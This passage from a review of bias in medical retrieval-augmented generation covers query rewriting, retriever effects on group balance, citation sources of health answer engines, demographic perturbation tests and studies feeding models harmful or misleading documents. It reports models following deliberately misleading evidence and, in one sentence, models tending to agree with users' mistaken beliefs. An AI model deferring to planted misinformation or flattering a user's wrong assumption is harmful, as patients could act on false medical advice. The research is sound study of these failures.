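Simple rewriting reduced the average t-statistic by 54%, far more than the other methods, but barely helped when the biases worked together. These results differ because the t-statistic falls both when the retriever's preference weakens and when noisier scores make a preference harder to detect. To check, Goyal and colleagues correlated the scores directly with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, from a low base of 0.11, and the correlation with repetition more than doubled. Rewriting had apparently made those two biases harder to detect without removing them.

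The imaginary passages worked better in the hostile test, but even the best method left the wrong document on top in 74% of cases. That method also involved training the rewriting model further on the test documents, which would be hard to do for a corpus of millions. On the other two retrievers, no method's accuracy exceeded 5.2%. The two measures also gave conflicting results for CoCoDR, where HyDE nearly doubled the t-statistic but raised accuracy tenfold. A developer would therefore have to test a rewriting method on their own retriever, and preferably on the final answers, which Goyal and colleagues did not examine.

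### Slanted search queries

A rewritten query can also contain an opinion. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that searches with imaginary articles, as HyDE does. The language model Llama 3.1 8B writes articles about a claim. BM25 uses these articles to select up to 5,000 candidates from a store of evidence, and an embedding model reranks them. For each of 500 claims, the researchers had the model write supporting, opposing and balanced articles, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

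The supporting and opposing articles produced a retrieval overlap of 0.42, which means that reversing the slant replaced about four documents in a list of ten. Results from the balanced articles were closer to those from the opposing articles (0.56) than the size of the deliberate slant would suggest. One cause may be that Llama refused to write 5.3% of the supporting articles, for claims such as "5G causes COVID-19", but only 0.1% of the others, so some searches for supporting evidence started from a refusal instead of an article.

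The system's verdicts hardly changed. With supporting articles, the share of claims it rated as supported rose 4 percentage points, and the other two versions changed no category by more than 0.8 points. This is good evidence that a large change in documents need not produce a large change in conclusions, but it may not extend to disputed medical questions. Professional fact-checkers had already examined these claims, and for a plainly false claim, most of the evidence will support the same verdict whichever query is used. The four possible verdicts also can't reflect a change of emphasis, which is often how a one-sided medical answer misleads.

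The way users word their questions also slants searches. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) compared questions that asked whether something was safe with questions that asked whether it was dangerous. In Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its ordinary search results, the pages cited for the two versions had an average overlap of 0.16, which means that two lists of ten would share fewer than three pages. The average for the AI search engine Perplexity was 0.31. A worried patient and a hopeful one may therefore see largely different evidence about the same treatment. These figures cover the pages cited, not all the pages the search returned, so the generator's choice of citations could account for part of the gap. The wording of a question can also affect the answer when the documents stay fixed.

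### Which component changes the balance between groups

Wu and colleagues swapped the parts of a RAG pipeline one at a time to see which most changed the balance between groups. In their main test, the system chose which of two Wikipedia subjects, one male and one female, was relevant to a topic. Both were relevant, so a fair system would name the man and the woman equally often.

The choice of retriever made the biggest difference. BM25 tilted the answers towards women and the embedding model E5-large tilted them towards men, while the smaller E5-base gave nearly balanced results. The corpus was the same each time, so changing the retriever alone could reverse the direction of the bias. With most of the methods, retrieving one document tilted the answers clearly towards women, but this tilt nearly disappeared with five documents.

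Components that compress the retrieved text or decide whether to search had little effect. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator with the 70-billion-parameter version shifted results towards men without much change in accuracy.

The retriever's influence depends partly on how the generator processes the documents it receives. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues supplied the two correct documents by hand and changed only their order. The group disparity was −0.13, in favour of men, when the man's document came first, and −0.01 when the woman's came first. Accuracy was about 96% or 97% either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

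Retrieval did not always increase the disparity. In a parallel test with European and non-European subjects, the language model alone favoured non-Europeans by 0.12, while basic RAG favoured Europeans by 0.03. But when neither subject was relevant, basic RAG increased the preference for women from 0.06 to 0.17 and reduced accuracy from 52% to 22%. These results come from older models answering multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia articles. They show that the choice of retriever can affect fairness, but not which retriever a hospital should buy.

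### How much of the retrieved text is relevant

Ranking errors have more influence when few of the retrieved passages are useful. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 18 medical experts judged the top 16 passages that MedCPT, a retriever designed for medical text, returned for 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The experts counted a passage as relevant only if it contained at least one fact necessary for a good answer.

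| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Needed facts found in the passages | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

On average, only about three and a half of the 16 retrieved passages were relevant. Replacing one relevant passage changes more than a quarter of the useful evidence, so a mild preference for one type of source could easily determine which evidence about a treatment reaches the generator. Retrieving more passages helped only slowly and brought in more irrelevant text.

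The poor search results also affected the answers. The experts compared answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with and without retrieval. When the search failed to find a needed fact, Llama included it in 39.4% of cases with retrieval, compared with 46.7% without. For GPT-4o the fall was smaller, from 58.1% to 56.4%. The models apparently left out facts they would otherwise have included, so a gap in the search results can become a gap in the answer. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully factual also fell, from 68% to 62%.

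Current retrievers and generators might do better. When the researchers reformulated the questions and filtered out irrelevant passages, average accuracy on medical exam questions rose above that of conventional RAG for all nine models they tested. But the two strongest models still did no better than without retrieval.

### Which sites health answer engines cite

Public answer engines search the open web, but their operators don't publish all the pages used for each answer. Researchers therefore count citations and often compare them with ordinary search results. This comparison can show how the two rankings differ, but not how far either one departs from the web as a whole.

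*Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) reports SE Ranking's analysis of 50,807 German health searches. SE Ranking is a search-marketing company that sells tools for tracking AI citations. YouTube was the most cited site in Google's AI Overviews, with 4.43% of 465,823 citations, although it ranked 11th in the ordinary results. Academic journals received 0.48% and German government institutions 0.39%. Only 36% of the cited links were among Google's top ten results for the same search.

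Those percentages depend heavily on how Deda sorted the sites. Judging by the study's other figures, the official health portal gesundheitsinformation.de received about 1.3% of citations, so the 0.39% for government must exclude it. The "more reliable" group, which got 34% of citations, includes online pharmacies, and the rest includes a respected public broadcaster. YouTube carries videos from hospitals as well as influencers. Of the 25 videos cited most often, 24 came from medical channels, though those 25 made up less than 1% of the YouTube links.

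*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, September 2026), an academic audit, found a similar but milder pattern in English. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of the 3,611 health questions tested. Overviews with citations cited 8.5 pages on average, but only 44.4% of the ordinary top five results. They cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often than the ordinary results listed them, and academic health systems and government services less often. The cited pages scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, but every difference was small, at most 0.19 standard deviations.

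Other studies suggest that the mix of sources depends heavily on the subject. On dietary supplements, *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports that 61.4% of the 3,081 links cited by Microsoft's Copilot led to unregulated medical websites, such as blogs. Links to "verified" sources made up 27.3%, and these included the websites of food and drug manufacturers. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which private clinics market stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers. When sellers publish most of the readable material on a treatment, a search that favors pages closely matching the question will tend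 to return the sellers' pages.

The balance reverses on a laboratory subject with little to sell. *AI dialogues in cartilage repair* found that 19 of ChatGPT's 20 answers about cartilage tissue engineering, and 13 of Google's 20, drew on government or academic sources. The mix of cited sources also changes over time and differs between products. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported industry data in which government health, research and regulatory sites had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explanatory sites had fallen. Most answers for logged-out free users involved no search, so ranking could not have skewed those answers.

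A tool built on medical literature can serve some places better than others. *Promise or Precaution* describes a trial of OpenEvidence in which 11 clinicians in six countries asked about ten common conditions, naming their institution and location in each query. Answers to US searches aligned better with treatment guidelines than answers to searches from elsewhere (p = 0.02). However, the clinicians rated the answers themselves and produced only 80 evaluations. The difference may reflect a corpus dominated by American guidelines, a retriever that fails to find local ones, or both.

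Citations may also be a poor guide to what shaped an answer. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. AI Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). The model may have relied mainly on its training, or written the answer first and then looked for matching pages. In either case, a count of cited sites would be a better measure of where Google sends its readers than of the evidence behind the answer.

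## Tests that change the patient's race, sex or age

In the two-entry vector example, adding a phrase about the patient's ethnicity moved a survey above the treatment guideline. Demographic perturbation tests check whether real systems make the same kind of error by changing the patient's race, sex or age in a medical question and comparing the results. Two recent studies of medical RAG reached opposite conclusions. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* (ICML 2026) reports that retrieval makes systems much more sensitive to the patient's demographics. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* (NeurIPS 2025) found that retrieval raised accuracy without creating new gaps between groups.

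### Building a test

Most of these tests start from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. Each question describes a case and lists several answers, one of them correct. Researchers can therefore score thousands of responses without having a doctor read them.

Before changing a patient's race, sex or age, researchers have to remove the questions whose answer depends on that attribute. Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DiversityMedQA*, had GPT-4 screen the 1,273 English questions in MedQA's test set. It rejected nearly half for each test, 602 for sex and 608 for ethnicity. After cleaning the lists by hand and adding questions from MedQA's training set, the team had 1,041 questions for sex and 1,068 for ethnicity. No medical professionals took part, and the team acknowledges that some unsuitable questions may remain. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging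 Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, used only 100 questions, but two medical experts confirmed that none of the answers depended on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

Researchers then edit the questions. Rawat and colleagues swapped every gendered detail, including pronouns, and added a line at the start stating the patient's ethnicity. Shaier and colleagues first made each question neutral ("a 23-year-old patient") and then added attributes and names in many combinations, which turned 100 questions into 16,700. The neutral version can show whether mentioning the patient's sex changes the answer, even when men and women get the same one.

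A careless edit to a patient's demographics can change the medical case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put an automatically generated phrase before each question. One question then began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman" and went on to describe the woman's double vision. Four of the six demographic versions changed the model's answer, but this doesn't show racial bias if the garbled sentence confused the model. Age and sex are also relevant to the diagnosis, because multiple sclerosis, one possible cause, usually begins in young adults and affects more women than men.

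Finally, the researchers compare the share of correct answers in each version or count how often the answer changes. Either way, they need to know how much a trivial edit would affect the results. When Shaier and colleagues replaced "patient" with "person" in the first sentence, 2% of answers changed, so only a rate well above 2% suggests that demographics affected the answers.

Multiple-choice tests also fail to detect biased explanations and omitted warnings. EquityMedQA, a group of seven question sets that Google researchers released in 2024, uses open-ended questions designed to elicit these faults, and human reviewers judge the answers. Some questions come in pairs that differ in the patient's identity, and reviewers consider whether the ideal answers should differ too. This method can keep questions where the attribute matters, but it requires far more reviewing. Ji and colleagues included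 EquityMedQA among their benchmarks.

### What these tests cannot show

A system can pass these tests by giving every patient the same bad answer. If most of the evidence on a drug comes from men, the system may recommend the same dose for men and women. The test will then show perfect consistency, even if the dose suits women less well.

The tests also rely on explicit labels. Real patients may reveal their background through dialect, spelling or where they live, and a system that ignores the word "Black" might still respond to those cues. The choice of label may also matter. One of the two systems that Shaier and colleagues tested lost 4 percentage points of accuracy when the question described the patient as "Black" but only 1 point for "African-American". That difference is three answers out of 100, so it may be chance.

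A failed test is also ambiguous. It shows that the system treats two patients differently, but if both answers are wrong, neither patient is harmed more than the other.

### The conflicting results

*Retrieval Shift* tested three medical RAG systems and two standalone language models on an altered version of the MedQA test set. The RAG systems were "substantially more sensitive" to the changes. The study attributes this to the search returning irrelevant documents that matched the patient's demographics. This happened even where the corpus had no strong demographic imbalance, so the study attributes the problem to how the retriever represents text. Filtering the results with a classifier solved only part of the problem. Ji and colleagues also found demographic disparities in both the retrieved documents and the correctness of answers.

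The NeurIPS study took 300 question pairs for sex and 300 for ethnicity from DiversityMedQA. It gave them to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without MedRAG, a retrieval toolkit for medicine. It tested two retrievers (BM25 and MedCPT) and two corpora (medical textbooks and StatPearls). Without retrieval, the model's first answer was right on 69% to 71% of the original questions, and changing the patient's sex or ethnicity made no significant difference. Retrieval raised accuracy to the low-to-mid 70s and introduced no new disparities.

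These results may not contradict each other. *Retrieval Shift* is about instability, while the NeurIPS study compares average accuracy, and a system can be unstable without favouring either group on average.

### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a system answers 300 questions about a man and the same 300 about a woman.

| Answer for the man | Answer for the woman | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 180 |
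| Right | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 45 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 15 |

The system answers 210 of the 300 questions (70%) correctly for each sex, so comparing accuracy reveals no bias. Yet 75 of the 300 answers (25%) change when the patient's sex is changed, although none should.

Shaier and colleagues found smaller versions of this pattern in real systems. They tested BioLinkBERT, a language model trained on PubMed abstracts, and QAGNN, which also draws on a knowledge graph of facts about diseases and drugs. In the three cases below, adding an attribute to the neutral question changed 6% of the answers, but the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain to a loss.

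| System and added attribute | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGNN, male | 1% | 3% | 2% | +2 points |
| BioLinkBERT, female | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| QAGNN, White | 4% | 0% | 2% | −4 points |

Some descriptions had much larger effects. BioLinkBERT changed 23% of its answers when the question described a homosexual woman. QAGNN changed up to 15% of its answers when the question gave an African American woman's sex, ethnicity and name. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because both systems answered only about 40% of the questions correctly and BioLinkBERT did not search for documents. But QAGNN's graph contained no demographic information. This suggests that removing such information from a system's sources isn't enough, because the model still gets the patient's race or sex from the question.

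Rawat and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy did not differ significantly between male and female patients, but that the model answered some questions differently for the two sexes when the case included phrases such as "crying" or "clutching abdomen".

### How large a gap 300 pairs can detect

The NeurIPS study used the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap in accuracy by the gap that chance would typically produce:

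z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ 2p(1 − p) ÷ n ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, p is their average and n is the number of questions in each version. A result counts as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 300 questions and accuracy around 70%, the denominator is 0.037, so a gap must be at least about 7.3 percentage points to be significant. The test would detect a true gap of 5 points only about 27% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 10.5 points for an 80% chance of detection.

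The null result is therefore good evidence against a very large gap for this model, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The evidence that retrieval helps is limited in the same way, since a rise from 70% to 74% on 300 questions gives a z of only about 1.1. The gain is more convincing because it appeared consistently across setups, although they all used the same questions and model.

The z-test also ignores the pairing. It treats the two sets of answers as if they came from unrelated questions, so differences in difficulty add noise that the design had removed. McNemar's test uses only the questions that the system got right for one patient and wrong for the other:

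χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose the system is right only for the man on 40 questions (b) and only for the woman on 22 (c), and its accuracy is 70% for the man and 64% for the woman. The difference is not significant on the z-test (p = 0.12) but is significant on McNemar's test (p = 0.02). Neither test would show a difference in the earlier example, where 30 changes in each direction cancelled out, so a study also needs to report the rate of changed answers.

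Asking each question several times adds less evidence than it seems to, because answers to the same question are not independent observations. Rawat and colleagues asked each question five times and found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did significantly worse when the patient was African, with a z of 6.4 across all the answers. Using only the first answers (35.1% correct for the original questions and 29.2% for the altered ones), z is about 2.9, which is still significant but much weaker evidence. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed no significant differences in accuracy.

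### How often answers change without retrieval

To attribute unstable answers to retrieval, researchers need to know how stable the model's answers are without it. Purkayastha and colleagues recently tested this by giving six models 150 MedQA questions without retrieval, adding six combinations of sex and race to each question. The answer changed in 1,097 (20.3%) of the 5,400 comparisons with the original question. The most accurate model, MedGemma 27B, was the most stable, and the least accurate, OpenBioLLM 8B, was the least stable. This makes sense because a small change to the question is more likely to change the answer when the model is unsure.

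The 20.3% probably overstates the effect of demographics. The contradictory sentences are one reason. Another is that the researchers chose questions at random without removing those where sex or race matters, which could be nearly half, judging by GPT-4's screening. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers partly random, so some would have changed even if the question had stayed the same. Randomness may not explain all the changes, though, because 47 of the 68 MedGemma changes that could be classified by direction were towards more aggressive care.

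A RAG system needs a stricter control because any added word can alter the search. Researchers could add an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as "left-handed", and count only the changes beyond those it causes. The documents retrieved in *Retrieval Shift* often matched the patient's group, which suggests a real demographic effect because noise from a longer question would not favour such documents.

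### Differences in corpus, retriever and question

The corpus may also explain part of the disagreement. Textbooks and StatPearls are organised mainly by disease. A collection of research papers is more likely to include studies of one disease in one population, which can match the patient closely without helping to answer the question. The NeurIPS system may therefore have had fewer misleading documents to retrieve.

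This is compatible with the finding that bias can be amplified without a strong imbalance in the corpus. A corpus with equal numbers of studies on Black, White and Asian patients still contains studies that match the race of a patient from any of these groups, and they may be retrieved because of that match.

Outside medicine, *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested the effect of documents directly by changing the collection that the models retrieved from. Averaged over six language models, stereotyped documents increased bias in all four categories, and documents that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. The documents' slant was the main influence on the answers. However, documents about stereotypes are an extreme case, and a medical collection may contain few of them.

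With BM25, mentioning the patient's race or ethnicity probably affects the ranking more when the question is short. A licensing exam question may include a patient's history, symptoms and test results, so "Hispanic" is only one of dozens of words that count towards the score. In a one-line question from a patient, that word could determine the ranking, as "Samoan" did in the earlier example. Tests based on exam questions may therefore underestimate the problem for patients who type short questions into a chatbot.

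### Testing the search separately from the answer

Testers can examine the search and the answer separately with metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering. They check whether the output changes as it should when the input changes, so they don't need to know the correct output. In fairness tests, the usual rule is that adding an irrelevant demographic term should not change the output.

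Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied this rule to three small language models. They combined 100 short texts with 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation and age to make 2,100 pairs. For each text, the system retrieved four online comments, and the model then judged whether the text was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers recorded a retrieval change whenever the number of toxic comments among the four changed, which happened in 29.1% of pairs.

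Their counts also show how often each model's answer changed when the retrieval changed and when it did not.

| Generator | Answers changed, all pairs | Retrieval changed | Retrieval did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.2% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| Nemotron 8B | 33.0% | 22.5% | 37.3% |

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that Mistral corrects bias from the retrieval, because its answers changed less often than the retrieval did, and that Nemotron adds to it. The last two columns suggest a different reading, since Mistral is the only model whose answers changed more often when the retrieval had changed. The other two models' answers changed less often when the retrieval had changed, so the retrieval can't easily explain their instability.

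Overall, 74% of the altered answers came from pairs with no recorded retrieval change. The demographic term in the prompt may have affected the answers directly, or the retrieved comments may have changed in ways that a count of toxic comments didn't capture, such as when one harmless comment replaced another.

Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the documents, so that the model gets the original question with the documents retrieved for the altered one, and the altered question with the original documents. If the answer changes when only the documents change, retrieval is responsible, whereas a change when only the question differs comes from the patient's description. The same experiment on medical questions would show how much of the instability in *Retrieval Shift* comes from the documents.

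Oliveira and colleagues also tested 99 general questions with a search of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. Adding demographic terms greatly changed which five passages the system retrieved. Average retrieval overlap was 0.55 for age terms, 0.40 for gender, 0.28 for sexual orientation and 0.20 for race. At an overlap of 0.20, two lists of five typically share fewer than two passages. When the researchers added "Hispanic" to a question about what people waste money on, the system retrieved passages about Hispanic identity and tried to build an answer from them. These passages resemble the irrelevant but demographically matched literature in the medical study.

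The researchers then reranked the passages using a graph of links between them, but the share of altered answers stayed at about 64.5%. The reranking covered only the top 20 passages from the original search. The 64.5% figure depends on a strict standard that counted two written answers as different unless their meanings were very similar.

These studies also show how the choice of terms can create an apparent pattern. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 conference paper by Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, identifies racial terms as the main cause of violations, but 10 of the 21 terms concerned race. The 2026 article adjusts for this and finds that sexual orientation terms changed the retrieval most often in the first experiment (35.6% of pairs, versus 28.8% for race).

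### How often developers test for fairness

The review of 157 healthcare evaluations by Zhao and colleagues can't show how often researchers run tests that change the patient's race, sex or age, because none of its categories covers fairness or demographic bias. They counted 45 studies with formal safety evaluations, but a study can test safety without comparing groups of patients. They recommend analysing subgroups when researchers test a system prospectively in clinical care, but only two of the 157 studies included a prospective clinical study.

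*Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, a 2026 protocol, describes another systematic review that may provide better figures. The review covers how researchers detect, measure and reduce bias in medical language models, with or without retrieval.

### When the search should respond to the patient

Retrieval can also make answers fairer by supplying evidence about groups that a model knows little about. Such evidence includes the warning against ACE inhibitors in pregnancy and research on how people with the CYP3A4 variant process drugs. A current guideline can also correct outdated claims about race that a model learned in training, such as the race adjustment to kidney function estimates.

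Direct evidence for this benefit is limited. The higher accuracy in the NeurIPS study is encouraging, but it came from questions where the patient's group should not have mattered. Outside medicine, *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar, 2026) compared a language model's social bias before and after adding retrieval and found that external context could reduce it.

Standard perturbation tests can't measure this benefit because they remove every question whose answer depends on the patient's group, which is where evidence about the group would help most. On the remaining questions, a search that responds to the patient's sex or race can only look unnecessary or harmful. A fuller test would keep both kinds of question and check that the system gives the same answer when the attribute is irrelevant and the correct different answers when it matters, for example for the same patient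 with and without a pregnancy.

*Retrieval Shift* calls for retrievers that represent a question the same way regardless of demographics. But if developers applied that to every question, the retriever could lose the cue that leads to the pregnancy warning. Shaier and colleagues raise the same objection to hiding demographic words from the model. They expect this would reduce bias but also performance, because those words are sometimes clinically important.

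## How the model turns conflicting or one-sided sources into an answer

After retrieval, the generator has the passages in its prompt and what it learned in training. The passages may conflict with each other or with what the model learned, but it still has to write one answer. How it resolves these conflicts determines answer-stage amplification, the skew that the generator adds.

To study this stage separately from retrieval, researchers choose the documents themselves. They mostly use health questions with known answers, so they can use changes in the model's accuracy to measure how much the documents affected its answers.

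### How documents shift an answer

A language model gives every possible next word a probability based on all the text in its prompt. For a yes-or-no question, a single number, the margin, expresses which way the model leans and how strongly:

margin = ln[ P(yes) ÷ P(no) ]

A margin of 0 means both answers are equally likely. A margin of 1 gives "yes" a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%.

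A simplified example shows how skew can grow. Suppose a generator is comparing options A and B, and each document that favours A adds 1 to its log-odds of recommending A, while each that favours B subtracts 1. If it has no initial preference and reads four documents for A and one for B, its log-odds reach 3. It would then recommend A in 95% of its answers, although only 80% of the documents favour A. If training had left its log-odds at −2, the same documents would raise them to 1, and it would recommend A in 73% of its answers.

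Training protects the model from false documents only where its knowledge is strong. An opposing document that lowers the log-odds of "yes" from 4 to 3 reduces the chance of that answer from 98% to 95%. If the log-odds start at 1, the same document lowers them to 0, and the chance falls from 73% to 50%. False documents should therefore do the most damage on obscure subjects, where the model has learned less.

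Developers usually instruct the generator to rely on the retrieved passages. A generator that does so will reproduce any skew in them, even if it learned in training about evidence that the search missed. For example, if the search returns only California decisions on noncompete clauses, the generator may tell an employee in Florida that their clause is void.

### One correct or incorrect document

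*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) measures how documents influence models' answers to 920 yes-or-no health questions. The questions come from a series of research competitions on health misinformation. Each question is paired with two web pages, one that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. For a question about vaping, one page links vape pens to "popcorn lung", a serious lung disease, and the other presents vaping as harmless. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions.

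| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 76.3% to 87.2% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 82.8% to 95.2% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 34.2% to 56.2% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 70.5% to 91.1% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 61.5% to 81.5% |

The incorrect page lowered accuracy by about 40 points, while the correct page raised it by only 9, largely because the models already answered most questions correctly. On net, the correct page cut the number of errors by about half, and the incorrect page cut the number of correct answers by about half.

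The models did no better with both pages than with none, even in the more favourable order. Adding the opposing view on a settled question can therefore cancel the benefit of retrieval, which is a problem for any remedy that balances the documents.

The models scored 42.5% with the incorrect page, even though the prompt told them to answer from the documents supplied. A model that always did so would have scored 0%. A prompt that encouraged the models to question the page might have produced a higher score.

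Larger commercial models also follow wrong documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave six models one document at a time and had them write full answers. Another model judged which side each answer took. The questions came from the same competitions, with 27 from 2021 about general treatments, such as toothpaste for pimples, and 22 from 2020 about COVID-19. Human assessors had already judged the documents helpful or harmful. The table shows how often the answers matched the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

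| Model | General: no document | General: helpful document | General: harmful document | COVID-19: no document | COVID-19: harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 86.3% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 86.3% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 86.3% | 62.0% |
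| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 95.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 90.8% | 57.9% |

The scores without documents are imprecise because there are so few questions. GPT-4.1's 88.9% is 24 right answers out of 27, with a confidence interval from 74% to 100%. But its fall to 37.7% when given a harmful document is far too large to be due to chance, and all six models show a similar fall.

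Harmful documents did less damage on COVID-19 questions, especially to GPT-5, which lost only 6 points. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers put more effort into training their models to resist misinformation about the pandemic. That fits the idea that strong prior knowledge protects a model, although the COVID-19 documents were also a different kind of text, news articles from early in the pandemic. Rare diseases and local employment rules get much less public attention than COVID-19, so models may be as easy to mislead about them as they were about toothpaste.

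### Which document comes first

In the experiment by Han and colleagues, reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by 2.1 to 19.3 percentage points, though the smallest gap was not statistically significant. Because each question had only two possible answers, the share of answers that changed and the gap in accuracy are enough to calculate how often each order helped.

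| Model | Answers that flipped | Right only when the correct page came first | Right only when it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 25.2% | 22.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.4% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

Phi-4 strongly favoured the first page. Llama's answers changed with page order just as often, but nearly a third of those changes went against the first page, so a preference for the first page explains only part of its instability. Qwen3.5-9B had almost no such preference, yet one in nine of its answers still depended on page order.

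One question asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the reference answer was yes. The correct page says exercise raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides, another blood fat. According to the incorrect page, exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability that rounds to 100% when the correct page came first, and gave "no" the same rounded probability when the incorrect page came first.

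A doctor could largely reconcile these two pages, because they are partly about different fats. A one-word answer can't explain that distinction, so the experiment may overstate the problem for systems that write full answers. The correct page supports "yes", but on its own it lowered Qwen3-8B's margin for "yes" from 16.6 to 5.9. Simply adding up the documents' influence can't account for this drop, because a supporting page could then only strengthen a "yes". It would also mean that the order of the pages made no difference.

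The order of the documents hardly mattered when Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document and one harmful or misleading one. In one comparison using documents written to mislead, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 39.1% of the time with the helpful document first and 45.0% with it second, and the confidence intervals overlapped. GPT-4.1 is probably much larger than the open models, and it wrote full answers. Either difference could explain why order had so little effect.

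If the generator gives more weight to the first passage, that would add to the retriever's bias toward short pages that repeat the question's words. Developers can check for this by running the same questions with the passages in reverse order.

### Eight documents against two

Real systems retrieve more than two passages, and one side may have a large majority. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 sets of ten passages, with eight on one side and two on the other. When eight were helpful, nearly all, and often all, of its answers were right.

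When eight passages were misleading, accuracy depended on how persuasive those passages were. On the general health questions, GPT-4.1 was right 26.0% of the time with one set of misleading passages but only 4.35% with another, even though the user's wording favoured the correct answer. On the COVID-19 questions, accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 93.8%.

If GPT-4.1's answers had followed the documents in proportion, about 80% would have been right with the helpful majority and about 20% with the misleading one. Instead, the answers favored the helpful majority by more than its share of the documents, and did the same with the most persuasive misleading majority. However, the majority's passages always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the majority's size from any effect of position. Most medical collections also contain few documents written to mislead.

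In a further test, a reranker chose the ten passages from the whole collection, so the skew can be compared at each stage. Helpful documents were about 13% of the collection but only 5% of the passages retrieved for the general health questions. With neutral wording, 13% of GPT-4.1's answers were right. The ranking made the skew worse, and the generator reduced it to roughly its original level, presumably by drawing on its training. The comparison is rough because long documents contribute more passages than short ones.

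### When the question suggests an answer

A leading question can change the answer even when the documents stay the same, as Amirshahi and colleagues showed by writing three versions of each question. One version was neutral, one assumed the correct answer and one assumed the wrong answer. Users who assumed that a treatment works mentioned their doctor's advice and asked how it works, while sceptical users had merely heard the claim and added "I don't believe that. Right?" These are GPT-4.1's results on the general health questions:

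| Document | User assumes the correct answer | Neutral | User assumes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

Without documents, GPT-4.1 scored about 22 points lower when the question contained a wrong assumption than when it was neutral. With a helpful document, the drop was only 5 points, so good retrieval can protect users from their mistaken beliefs. But in a complete system, the question's wording would also affect which documents are retrieved. A user who wrongly believes a treatment works may be more likely to get a harmful document, and the model also tends to agree with the user.

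The study reports the same pattern for all models and both sets of questions, but its COVID-19 results contain exceptions. For example, with a helpful document, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the user assumed the correct answer and 95.8% when the user assumed the wrong one. The wording also mixes the user's belief with its source, so a model that agrees with "my doctor told me" may be deferring to the doctor rather than the user.

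### Confidence and declining to answer

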